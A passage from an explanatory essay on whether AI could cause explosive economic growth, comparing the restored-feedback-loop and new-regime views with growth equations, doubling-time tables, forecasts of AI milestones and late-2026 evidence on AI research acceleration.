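| 3 | 0.33 | 4.4 years | 5 weeks | 4.8 years |
| 5 | 0.2 | 5.8 years | 3 months | 7.7 years |
| Never | 0 | 10 years | 1 year | never |

Every row starts with a one-year doubling. Roodman's value falls inside the range, but the two estimates are largely independent, since Roodman's comes from ancient economies and the range comes from modern manufacturing costs. Under the economy-wide estimate of three doublings, growth would speed up more slowly than Roodman's curve implies. Even the weakest loop in the table would shorten the time for a thousandfold increase from ten years to less than six.

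A B of 0.33 is also well below the 0.70 to 0.85 that the earlier growth equations, with λ at 1 and β at 3, gave for AI workers. Those equations assumed that the stock of machines always keeps pace with output. In the robot calculation, machines take time to build, so growth can speed up only as fast as machines become easier to make. The lower figure is therefore more realistic once the economy is doubling every year.

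Davidson and Hadshar don't expect the acceleration to continue forever. They look to biology for an upper limit, since animals are also machines that reproduce. In good conditions, rat populations double in about six weeks and fruit fly populations in days. Bacteria are faster still, but they may be too simple to build a modern economy. Davidson and Hadshar think robot populations might eventually double in days or weeks. The comparison shows that something with a brain can reproduce that fast, but not that anyone can build machines that do so while also making chips and power lines.

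### Why delays rule out infinity

The growth equation leaves out how long each trip around a feedback loop takes. Ord calls this the generation time, by analogy with the time between the birth of parents and that of their children.

If generation time can't fall below some minimum, only a limited number of trips can take place before any given date. Each trip adds a finite amount, however large, so the total is finite too. Suppose each trip takes a year and squares the size of the economy, measured in some unit, taking it from 10 to 100, then to 10,000 and then to 100 million. Growth is far faster than exponential, but the economy is still finite in every year.

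Growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if generation time, the time each trip takes, shrinks towards zero fast enough. If the trips take a year, six months, three months and so on, infinitely many fit into two years. But if they take a year, then a half, a third and a quarter of a year, the total time grows without limit. The first thousand trips take about 7.5 years and the first million about 14.4. Once infinitely many trips fit into a finite period, each needs to add only a fixed amount for the total to become infinite, so shortening the trips matters more than increasing the gain from each one.

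Ord also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without an end date even if there are no delays. One example is

dA/dt = A × log(A)

Here A is the capability of AI systems, and its growth rate is proportional to log(A). If the growth rate is 10% when A is 10, it is 20% when A is 100 and 30% when A is 1,000. The growth rate keeps rising, but too slowly for A to reach infinity in finite time. In models without delays, only a narrow range of equations produces this kind of growth. When each trip takes a minimum time, it occurs whenever the gains from each trip rise more than in proportion to A.

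The same reasoning applies to factories. Let a be the amount of new capital that each unit of capital produces in a year, d the delay before new capital starts working, and g the growth rate. The capital that starts work today comes from output produced d years ago, when the economy was smaller by a factor of e^(−g×d). If the economy reinvests everything and nothing wears out, then

g = a × e^(−g×d)

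The table shows what this means when new capital takes six months to start working.

| New capital per unit of capital per year | Doubling time without a delay | Doubling time with a six-month delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8 months | 12 months |
| 10 | 25 days | 3 months |
| 100 | 2.5 days | 6 weeks |

If capital took no time to build, making it a hundred times as productive would make growth a hundred times as fast. With the construction delay, growth would be only about eight times as fast. Each unit of capital may start producing many others before the first of them are finished, so the doubling time can be shorter than the delay and is not the same as the generation time. Ord stresses this difference because a shrinking doubling time shows that growth is faster than exponential, but growth can lead to infinity only if the generation time shrinks.

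AI would shorten some generation times far more than others.

| Loop | Approximate time for one trip |
| --- | --- |
| People raise children who become parents | 25 years |
| Engineers develop a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology | decades |
| Factories build more factories | 1–2 years, or about 6 months at best |
| An AI company improves how it trains its next model | months |
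| An AI system rewrites the software that gives it instructions and tools | seconds |

If a six-month factory loop replaced the 25-year human loop and brought the same percentage gain per cycle, growth would be 50 times as fast. The fastest loops each improve only a small part of the whole system. For example, an AI system that keeps rewriting its own instructions will soon run out of improvements unless the underlying model gets better too. Ord expects AI to shorten most of these loops substantially, but thinks each has some minimum length. The slow loops then limit growth unless the fast ones can replace them.

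### When the two paths meet

A minimum generation time can turn a restored loop into a new regime. Ord describes how this might happen to AI capability. At first, human researchers produce steady exponential growth. As AI takes over their work, each trip around the loop gets shorter and growth speeds up. Once the trips can't get any shorter, growth is exponential again, at a much higher rate. Finally, capability approaches some limit and growth slows.

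The economy could follow the same sequence. Suppose its doubling time is one year, B is 0.55, and growth can't outpace a rat population, which doubles every six weeks. The growth rate has to rise about 8.7-fold to reach that limit, which takes a 51-fold increase in output and about 2.8 years. After that, the economy doubles every six weeks. A future historian with only a few figures for the century would see two steady growth rates with a brief transition between them, which is how Hanson describes the past.

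Once trips around the feedback loop reach their minimum generation time, growth depends on how much each trip adds to output. If each one raises output by the same percentage, growth is steady. Ord considers this quite plausible, though he doesn't prove it. If better technology or more research keeps raising the percentage, growth continues to accelerate without ever reaching infinity. If improvements become harder to find and the percentage falls, growth slows down.

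Roodman observed that a cascade of ever faster growth modes would also lead to a singularity. Suppose, using numbers close to Hanson's, that the next mode doubles output every two weeks and lasts for eight doublings, and that each later mode also lasts for eight doublings but is 170 times as fast as the one before. The first mode lasts 16 weeks. The second doubles output about every two hours and lasts 16 hours, and the third lasts less than six minutes. All the later modes together add only seconds. Output would therefore reach infinity less than 17 weeks after the first mode began, even though growth is steady within each mode.

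Physical limits would stop either path long before that. If energy use rises in step with output, the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface could support about 12 more doublings of output. An economy that doubled every year would complete them in about 12 years, the restored loop with the six-week limit in about three and a half years, and a regime that doubled every two weeks in about six months. The slowest and fastest of these are both steady regimes, so the speed of a new regime could matter more than whether growth was steady or accelerating.

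## When fast growth would begin and how long the changeover would take

One way to date an explosion of growth is to extend a curve fitted to past data until it reaches infinity. Von Foerster's 1960 curve, fitted to 24 estimates of world population, gave 13 November 2026, with an error of five and a half years either way. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, quoted in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), says the exact day was a joke because it was von Foerster's birthday.

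On this curve, each doubling of population takes about half the time left. Population was doubling about every 30 years in 1960. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, explains that the curve put the doubling time at five years in 2016 and six months in late 2025. The formula matched the actual population well until the 1990s, even though population growth had peaked in 1968. The growth rate on such a curve is roughly one divided by the number of years left, or 1.7% in 1968, when the actual rate was 2.1%. By 1990 the curve's growth rate was 2.7%, and actual growth had been slowing for two decades. The early excess offset the later shortfall, so the total stayed near the curve long after the actual growth rate had fallen below the curve's.

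Von Foerster didn't expect the population explosion to happen. Rocha (2026) points out in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* that the discussion section of von Foerster's paper suggests social, biological or ecological limits would act as a "people-stat" and keep population within bounds.

Roodman's curve for GWP has the same weakness. It reaches $500 trillion in 2037 and gives about $79 trillion for 2019, close to the actual $74 trillion. But its growth rate for 2019 is about twice the actual rate, so the close match to the level of output is weak evidence that the curve still describes growth.

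Roodman puts the median date of infinite output at 2047, with a 95% confidence range of 16 years either way. That range measures how precisely the data determine the median, and individual simulated futures vary more. Davidson used the same model to estimate the first year of growth above 30%. The median is 2043, and 80% of the simulated futures first pass 30% between 2034 and 2065.

In the model, the chance that growth never explodes is one in 10^69. A probability that small must leave out the possibility that the equation is wrong. When Roodman started the simulations in 10,000 BCE, the median date at which they reached infinity was 1527.

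Extending the recent growth record instead of the ancient one produces no explosion in growth. In a survey that Davidson cites, every expert thought it 90% likely that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. The organisers had shown the experts growth rates only for the twentieth century, and did not ask about AI or about outcomes with less than a 10% chance.

### What restoring the old trend would mean

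On the restored-loop view, 2043 and 2047 aren't forecasts, because Roodman's equation assumes the loop is closed, and it has been open for more than a century. Davidson therefore trusts such models only if AI closes the loop again. They may describe what happens after AI workers arrive, but they can't predict when that will be.

We can still ask what would happen if AI restored the old trend exactly, with the same values of s and B in the growth equation. A simplified calculation, without shocks or depreciation, uses the relation

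growth rate = 1 / (B × years left)

2019 was 28 years before 2047. With B at 0.55, the growth rate in 2019 is 1 / (0.55 × 28), or about 6.5% a year. It reaches 30% a year in 2041, about 22 years after the start, when 1 / (0.55 × 0.30), or about 6 years, are left.

The growth equation gives the same answer. On this path, output rises about 16-fold in those 22 years. The growth rate scales with output to the power 0.55, so it rises by a factor of about 4.6 (16^0.55), from 6.5% to 30%. Davidson's simulations, which include the shocks, give a median only two years later.

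The next table gives results for later restart dates, assuming that GWP grows by 3% a year until the restart. In the middle columns, growth jumps at once to the rate that the old equation gives for an economy of that size. In the last column, AI restores only the exponent B, so growth starts at 3% and speeds up.

| Year AI closes the loop | Growth just after the jump | Year growth reaches 30%, with the jump | Year growth reaches 30%, starting from 3% |
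| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 6.5% | 2041 | about 2074 |
| 2030 | 7.8% | 2047 | about 2085 |
| 2040 | 9.1% | 2054 | about 2095 |

Restoring the old trend would therefore be fairly slow. Even with the jump, explosive growth would come 14 to 22 years after AI closed the loop, and without the jump it would take more than 50. The table also shows why dates read off the curve keep getting later. Eleven more years of 3% growth move the first year of explosive growth from 2041 to 2047.

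For a faster start, AI workers would have to multiply faster than people ever did. With Kremer's illustrative output shares, growth in output is

growth of technology + 0.3 × growth of capital + 0.6 × growth of labour

If output and capital both grew by 30% a year while the number of workers grew by only 2.1%, the peak rate for world population, technology would have to improve by almost 20% a year. If the number of AI workers also grew by 30%, technology would have to improve by only 3% a year.

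In the growth equation, 30% growth immediately after a restart in 2030 requires s to be nearly four times its historical value. That could well happen, because factories can produce chips and robots much faster than parents can raise children. In that case, though, we couldn't use human history to predict when the acceleration would start or how fast it would be at first.

### Hanson's dates for the next growth mode

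Hanson also estimated when the industrial mode would end by assuming that it would last for as many doublings as one of the earlier modes. He gives ten dates, which depend on the model, the way of counting doublings and the earlier mode used for comparison.

| Model and what it counts | If industry lasts as long as an earlier economic mode | If it lasts as long as the growth of animal brains |
| --- | --- | --- |
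| Sum of exponentials, growth in world product | 1963, 2032 or 2066 | 2162 |
| Preferred fit, growth in world product | 1976 or 1996 | 2072 |
| Preferred fit, growth of the mode itself while it dominates | 2067 or 2075 | 2120 |

Three of the dates had already passed when Hanson published them. The dates spread over two centuries because, in the first row, earlier modes lasted anywhere from about 3 to 16 doublings, and each doubling of an industrial economy takes about 15 years. That difference of 13 doublings amounts to 195 years, nearly the whole span from 1963 to 2162.

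How we count doublings matters almost as much. In the preferred fit, farming lasted for about 7.6 doublings. If we count all the growth in world product that industry has added, industry passed that number in 1976. If we count only from 2020, when industry becomes the larger part of the economy in this fit, 7.6 doublings of 6.3 years each last until 2067. We have no historical basis for choosing between these dates, which are 91 years apart. At today's doubling time of about 23 years, 7.6 doublings would take about 175 years.

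The same problem appeared when Hanson used only data up to 1900. The doubling time of industry in his preferred fit barely changed, but the date at which industry would become dominant moved from 2020 to about 2060. Hanson concluded that his estimates of timing were less reliable than his estimates of speed.

In the later post *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson expected the next growth mode "within a century or so". A commenter objected that this was hardly a prediction, because most of its readers would be dead before anyone could check it.

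### When AI could replace most labour

Both views therefore need a date for when AI can do most of the work that people do. Hanson's paper mentioned that some observers in 2000 expected computers to replace most human labour once a desktop machine matched the raw computing ability of the brain, which they put in the mid-2020s. It is now late 2026, and people still do most of the work.

The current forecasts with the earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios and forecasts of AI progress. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) covers two milestones. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. All the forecasters think this will probably happen in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. The second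 is AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. They give this a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

Lifland and colleagues' main evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues convert this to a 1.7-fold acceleration caused by AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of an acceleration that large by November was below 4% even in their most aggressive model.

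They then extended several trends, including the quality of AI systems' research judgment and the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does. The resulting dates for the superhuman researcher range from February 2027 to mid-2028. Several of the methods draw on the same company's recent progress, so their agreement should count for less. METR also said it would not be surprised by a total speed-up of only 1.3-fold. If AI still accounted for 80% of that speed-up, its own contribution would be about 1.2-fold, and the case for 2027 would be much weaker.

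The group has changed its dates quickly before. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 after three months. In August he still put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50%. Forecasts that move by a year or more within a few months can't be accurate to the year, although the recent shifts have all been toward earlier dates.

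Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who defend the possibility of explosive growth, gave a much slower forecast when Patel interviewed them in 2025 for *AGI is still 30 years away*. Erdil expected AI that could do everything a remote worker does around 2045, and Besiroglu expected it about five years sooner.

Their argument starts from the computing power used to train AI, which had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude in about ten years. In that time AI had gained roughly one major ability every three years, first games, then language, then reasoning. They thought several more were missing, such as staying coherent over very long tasks. But computing power could grow by only another three or four orders of magnitude before it took up a sizeable share of world output. At the past rate of about three orders of magnitude per ability, that would be enough for about one more.

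Faster progress since then counts against this argument. If AI research at a leading company now moves at twice its old pace, the old ratio is a poor guide to how much computing power the next ability needs. Erdil's point about jobs has held up better. Booking flights takes up a small part of a travel agent's working day, and AI that can do each of the agent's tasks separately may still be unable to combine them to do the whole job.

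Binder reports that, as of August 2026, researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code, but his attempts to automate his own job had failed. He thought nobody knew whether AI that can do all human cognitive work would arrive in 2030 or 2050.

The milestones also differ in how much of the economy they cover. A superhuman AI researcher would automate the research that improves AI software, and AI that can do all white-collar work would replace people in research and management. Neither would by itself put robots in factories. Binder argues that the gap between remote and physical work is small, because an AI that can do every remote job, including jobs that need real-time control and spatial reasoning, can also operate a robot. Even so, the robots would have to be built before AI could take over physical work.

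Some of the changeover would happen before AI could do everything. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes Davidson's 2023 estimate that it would take about three years to go from AI that can do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them. That estimate covers only what AI is able to do, and firms would need longer to put the systems to work.

### A fast sector inside a slow economy

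Once an automated sector can expand by itself, the length of the changeover depends on how small the sector is at the start. In Christiano's scenario, the sector doubles every one to two years. If it begins at 1% of world output and the rest of the economy grows by 3% a year, it would be as large as the rest of the economy after about 7 to 15 years.

When the sector is 1% of output, the rest of the economy is 99 times as large. To reach half of output, the sector has to grow 99-fold relative to the rest, which is 6.6 doublings. If the sector doubles every year, this takes about 7 years rather than 6.6, because the rest is growing too. If it doubles every two years, it takes about 14.5 years.

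| Sector's share of output | Years since 1%, doubling every year | World growth over the next year | Years since 1%, doubling every two years | World growth over the next year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0 | 4% | 0 | 3% |
| 5% | 2.5 | 8% | 5.2 | 5% |
| 10% | 3.6 | 13% | 7.6 | 7% |
| 25% | 5.3 | 27% | 11 | 13% |
| 50% | 6.9 | 52% | 14.5 | 22% |

If the sector starts at 1% of output and doubles every year, world growth passes the 30% threshold for explosive growth after about five and a half years, when the sector makes up 28% of output. If it doubles every two years, world growth takes more than 17 years to pass 30%, and the sector by then makes up 70% of output.

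A fast-growing sector can expand for years before it has much effect on world growth. A sector that doubles every year takes as long to get from 0.01% of output to 1% as from 1% to half, and during the first period it adds less than one percentage point to world growth. The table keeps relative prices fixed. If automated goods became cheaper, the second period would take longer, because the sector would need more physical growth to reach the same share of spending.

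World growth speeds up throughout the table only because the fast-growing part of the economy makes up a rising share of output. Neither part's own growth speeds up. On the new-regime view, the acceleration would end once the fast-growing part made up nearly all of output. On the restored-loop view, that part's own growth rate would also be rising, so the changeover would be shorter and would not end in steady growth.

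### Why Hanson's changeover takes about five years

Hanson expects the next change of growth mode to take about five years, although the change to industry took centuries. In his calculation, the two transitions have the same shape, but the economy's doubling time differs.

In Hanson's formula for combining two growth modes, the growth rate moves from a tenth to nine tenths of the way to the new rate while the new mode grows by a factor of 81^(1/a) relative to the old one. For industry, the parameter a is 0.094, which gives about 67 doublings, or more than four centuries at 6.3 years each. Hanson's example of a next mode doubles every 2.3 weeks, so 67 doublings would take about three years.

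In Hanson's illustration, the new mode first noticeably affects growth in 2041. By 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than it did from two million BCE until 2040. Hanson chose 2041 only as an example, and the path would look much the same from any other starting date.

The short changeover therefore depends on the extremely fast mode that follows it. The table shows the same calculation with a slower mode, in which the economy doubles once a year, and with other values of a.

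| How the new mode combines with the old | Doublings needed | If the new mode doubles every 2.3 weeks | If it doubles every year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As industry did with farming (a = 0.094) | 67 | 3 years | 70 years |
| As two separate sectors (a = 1) | 6.3 | 15 weeks | 6.6 years |
| As farming did with hunting (a = 2.4) | 2.6 | 6 weeks | 2.8 years |

If the automated economy doubled once a year and depended on the human economy as much as industry depended on farming, the changeover would take most of a century. At that speed, it would take a few years only if machines replaced human work instead of complementing it. Christiano's case, a simple sum of two sectors, falls between Hanson's two historical examples.

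### How long it takes to rebuild industry

In these calculations, the new sector starts at full speed. Today's economy couldn't support that, because it makes a lot of consumer goods and too few machines and metals. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, Binder calculates how long shifting production would take, starting from the moment when AI and robots can do all the work.

A simple version has investors building a fully automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes and also receives a fixed share of the ordinary economy's output. Total output doubles when the new sector matches the old economy, after

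years = ln(1 + g × k / i) / g

Here g is the self-reproduction rate, k is the amount of capital needed for one dollar of yearly output, and i is the share of ordinary output that goes into the new sector. If g is 0.6 a year, k is 3 and i is 13%, about what the United States now invests in buildings, equipment and housing, the wait is 4.5 years. If i is only 0.1%, the wait is 12.5 years. Binder's own figures are about five and twelve years. Cutting investment by a factor of 130 makes the wait less than three times as long because most of the growth comes from the sector's own reinvestment.

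The full version covers 71 industries. A planner decides how much each one produces and invests, without letting consumption fall below its present level. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months, since it is currently small compared with what rapid growth requires. Energy grows the slowest of the essential industries because it is already a large part of the economy and power plants require a lot of capital. Binder therefore uses energy output as a rough measure of the size of the whole economy.

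| Assumptions after full automation | Years until energy output doubles | Years until it has doubled twice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Factories keep their current hours | 4.3 | 6.2 |
| Factories run day and night | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| Day and night, half of output saved, construction takes six months | 4.3 | 6.6 |
| Day and night, 30% of output saved, construction takes a year | 6.7 | more than 10 |

In the third row, energy output grows by an average of 17% a year during the first doubling and 35% during the second. Even after complete automation, physical growth would take about four years to reach an average of more than 30% a year.

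Binder finds that reusing the old economy's buildings and equipment would shorten the changeover by a few months at most. The United States has about $50 trillion worth of this capital, but people still need most of it, and much of the rest is of little use for building factories. Robots are not the main constraint, because their number grows from almost none to tens of millions within a few years.

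These results are optimistic because the model assumes a planner. Real investors would have to discover from prices which industries were short of capacity, and the first automated building sites would probably be slow. Binder also notes that starting the model from the present economy makes the results too pessimistic, because firms would probably have moved a good deal of production towards machinery and automation by the time AI could do all the work.

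Binder treats the time firms take to adopt AI as a minor delay, because a few years hardly matter when the technology might arrive in 2030 or in 2050. That seems right if the AI arrives in 2045, Erdil's date. Adding the 4.3 years from the third row puts the first doubling of energy output at about 2049, so most of the wait is for the AI. But on the AI Futures Project's dates, AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive at the start of 2028. If it could run robots immediately, the first doubling would come in about 2032, and building the factories and power plants would take much longer than waiting for the AI.

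## What measurements would tell the two views apart

Growth would rise at first on either view, so a rise alone wouldn't show which is right. Four measurements could help.

| What to measure | Favours the restored loop | Favours a new regime | Favours neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doubling time of the automated part of the economy | It keeps getting shorter | It settles | Growth falls back because people still do essential tasks |
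| AI labour once its share of spending stops rising | It grows with output | It also grows with output | It stalls |
| Response of technology to more research | Large compared with the income share of fixed inputs | Close to zero | Any response, as long as people still do most production |
| Time for one trip around the feedback loop | It keeps shrinking and each trip gains as much as before | It reaches a minimum and each trip brings the same percentage gain | It shrinks only because each trip achieves less |

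The doubling time of the fast-growing sector is a better measure than total growth, which rises as that sector takes over the economy even if the sector itself never speeds up. If the old acceleration resumes, with a doubling time that starts at 12 months and B at 0.33, the next doublings take about 9.5, 7.6 and 6 months, whereas in a new regime they would all take 12. An observer would need two or three years of good data to see the difference, and the acceleration might still be temporary, as in the model by Growiec and colleagues.

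On both views, an automated economy turns part of its output into more AI workers. Measuring whether AI labour rises with output therefore can't tell the views apart, but it can show whether either has begun to apply. This test is reliable only once the share of spending that goes to chips levels off. If AI labour still keeps pace with output then, output is supporting it, as it once supported population.

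The two views differ most over how technology responds to research. Suppose people and AI systems together do 30% more research every year for a long period, and productivity grows by 10% a year. The ratio of productivity growth to research growth is one third, as in the modern record. In an economy where machines do all the work and 5% of income goes to natural resources, growth accelerates if this ratio is above 5%. If productivity grew by only 0.3% a year, the ratio would be 1%, and most growth would come from adding machines. Even with no improvement in technology, each doubling of the machines would lower the growth rate by only about 3%, so growth would look steady for a long time.

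Generation time, the time for one trip, doesn't show whether growth is accelerating unless we also know the gain from each trip. An AI company that releases models twice as often, with half the improvement in each, isn't progressing any faster. Growth can also accelerate while generation time stays constant, if the percentage gain from each trip rises.

### How early an observer could tell

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, calculate how soon an observer could distinguish accelerating AI progress from steady progress. In their model, progress comes in separate ideas. Each idea multiplies AI capability, A, by 1 + h, and the wait for the next one is random. On average, ideas arrive at the rate

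κ × A^ε, with ε = λ − β

Here κ sets the overall pace, and λ and β have the same meaning as in the software loop with fixed computing power. If ε is 0, ideas keep arriving at the same rate and progress is exponential. If ε is above 0, each idea makes the next one arrive sooner, and infinitely many arrive in a finite time. Chance affects only when this happens.

The observer in the model has an unrealistically easy job. They know the starting rate, they know exactly how fast ideas would speed up if progress were accelerating, and they see every idea arrive. After n ideas they decide once between the two possibilities, with at most a 5% chance of error whichever is true. If ideas are small, the number they need is about

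n = 3.19 / ℓ^(2/3), with ℓ = ε × ln(1 + h)

where ℓ measures how much each idea speeds up the next. If ℓ is an eighth as large, the observer needs four times as many ideas. But those ideas add up to only half as much acceleration, so the observer can decide at an earlier stage.

In a numerical example, Li and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which make ε 0.39, and a starting pace of one doubling every 4.5 months. If each idea doubles capability, ℓ is 0.39 × 0.693, or 0.27, and each idea raises the arrival rate by 31%. The formula gives about 8 ideas, and the exact answer is 9. The average wait falls from 4.5 months to 3.4, then 2.6, reaching about two weeks for the ninth idea. The nine doublings take 17.3 months on average, compared with 40.5 months at a steady pace.

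This difference is hard to spot because single waits vary a great deal. Even at the steady rate, one wait in four would be shorter than 1.3 months. By the time the observer can decide, capability has risen 512-fold and, on average, only 1.7 months remain before it becomes infinite in the model.

| Gain from each idea | Ideas needed | Average time until the decision | Average time left | Rise in capability by then |
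| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months | 3.6-fold |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months | 17-fold |
| 100% | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months | 512-fold |
| 900% | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months | 100,000-fold |

An observer can decide between the two views early if progress comes from many small ideas, because chance averages out. If it comes from a few large breakthroughs, the record is so noisy that the observer can't decide until near the end.

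Real observers would do worse. Li and colleagues expect, but haven't proved, that observers who didn't know the starting rate would need about 1.6 times as many ideas. For ideas that double capability, that means about 14 instead of 9, which would leave roughly two weeks. If observers also didn't know how strong the acceleration might be, no fixed number of ideas would be enough, because a very weak acceleration looks almost the same as steady progress. Real observers would also see model releases and benchmark scores instead of ideas. The 5% error limit covers a single decision, so someone who checked again after every idea would raise more false alarms.

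Li and colleagues analyse deployment delays in a separate model and don't calculate a detection limit for it. A better AI system can't help with research until a company has trained and deployed it, so research effort in this model depends on capability some months earlier. As in Ord's analysis, a fixed delay prevents capability from becoming infinite at a finite date, so the observer no longer has a deadline for detecting the acceleration, though growth is still faster than exponential. With a three-month delay, the logarithm of capability eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. A hundredfold gain would become ten-thousandfold after 6.4 months and 100-millionfold after another 6.4. The delay would probably also postpone the first signs of acceleration.

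Without a delay, waiting for certainty risks leaving too little time to respond. If each idea doubles capability, there is always a 5% chance that the remaining time is less than about 2.1 times the current doubling time. To have a 95% chance of being ready in time, a response that takes a year to prepare must therefore begin while doublings still take at least 5.6 months. In the numerical case they take 4.5 months at the start, so it would already be too late to have that chance.

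The test is about AI capability. Even a clear positive result for gross world product (GWP) would not decide between the two views, because total growth also speeds up during a transition to a new regime.

### AI research in late 2026

The best current evidence comes from inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how researchers use AI agents and how this affects their work. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents ran for 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day in October. They completed 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. Part of the improvement may come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks to delegate.

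The results were also uneven. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). In a September report with the same main title, OpenAI warned that overall progress probably wouldn't keep pace with such measures, because the hardest tasks to automate take up a growing share of researchers' effort.

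AI labour at OpenAI is growing much faster than any economy could support for long. At list prices, the median researcher used a little over $600 worth of agents a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October, which fits Emberson's finding in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Another year at that pace would bring the figure to almost $10 million a day. The growth so far shows that the company is moving resources to AI labour, but it can't show whether AI labour will rise with output once that shift ends.

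A large rise in activity can lead to a smaller rise in results. At Anthropic, for example, contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) infers that coding agents have more than doubled the output of the company's researchers, assuming that new code is as good and concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on a capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did earlier, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It also reports that other analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including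 models from all developers gave 1.4. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

The shape of the speed-up is even less certain than its size. Epoch AI fitted several curves to measures of AI capability. On three measures combined, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as other models. On any one of these measures, several accelerating curves also fitted well, and a fourth measure showed no acceleration. It is therefore hard to tell a jump to a faster steady pace from continuous acceleration, even with recent data that are far better than the ancient population record.

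*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured something closer to how results respond to research effort. On eight AI research problems, a model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent did the programming. Human experts worked under the same conditions. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best expert on each problem, with a confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before.

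By contrast, the quality of the models' final results relative to the experts' has doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023, with no acceleration. Both trends can hold if a model reaches the expert's result much sooner and then finds further improvement difficult, as we should expect if ideas get harder to find. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the efficiency trend into the AI Futures Project's model, the probability that better experimental judgment alone would lead to a singularity rose from 51% to 88%, but that calculation leaves out the steadier trend in final results. The problems also had quick feedback and answers that were easy to check, unlike much other research.

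By contrast, Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Better data could resolve some of this disagreement. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people, data and computing power, and what share of technical advances AI produces. The first two would help show how much progress comes from better ideas and how much from larger budgets.

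Faster AI research has little direct effect on GWP because that research is a small part of the world economy. If it accounts for a thousandth of output, doubling its productivity would halve its cost, a one-time saving of 0.05% of output. Any larger gain has to come from people using the resulting models in the rest of the economy, which takes time and depends on what the models can do there.

### Growth, productivity and Nordhaus's tests

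Output per hour is a better guide than GDP growth to whether AI is making people more productive, because building a data centre adds to GDP even if the AI inside helps no one produce more. Axios reported in November that the government's revised estimate of American GDP growth for the third quarter of 2026 was an annual rate of 4.3%, but that covers only one quarter, and part of the growth came from investment in AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that output per hour was only 2.1% higher than a year earlier.

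Spending on AI computing is still small relative to the economy, since information-processing equipment of all kinds accounts for less than 2% of US GDP. A 2% share could double only five times before it approached two thirds of GDP.

The economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs of explosive growth in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, which he circulated in 2015 and published in 2021. His tests start from the elasticity of substitution between information capital, such as computers and software, and other inputs. If this elasticity is above 1, then as computing gets cheaper, information capital takes a growing share of income and growth eventually accelerates. The table shows four of the signs he looked for.

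| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's finding | Late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Productivity growth speeds up | No | Still no clear sign |
| Capital's share of income rises | Yes | Yes, probably more strongly |
| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | Yes | Yes, probably faster |
| Capital grows faster than output | No | Probably still no |

Most of his tests were negative, and he concluded that a singularity was not near. Extending the positive trends put it roughly a century away.

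Current data would strengthen the positive results more than they would reverse the negative ones. Employee pay and benefits fell to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, and the International Business Times reported in December that 2026 could be the first year below half since records began in 1929. AI could be one cause, but profits rising for other reasons would have the same effect. Capital's share would also rise under both views, so a rise can't distinguish between them.

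The ratio of capital to output would rise slowly even during a very large building boom. If the economy's capital is worth three years of output, investing an extra 1% of GDP every year for a decade would raise the ratio from 3 to at most about 3.1.
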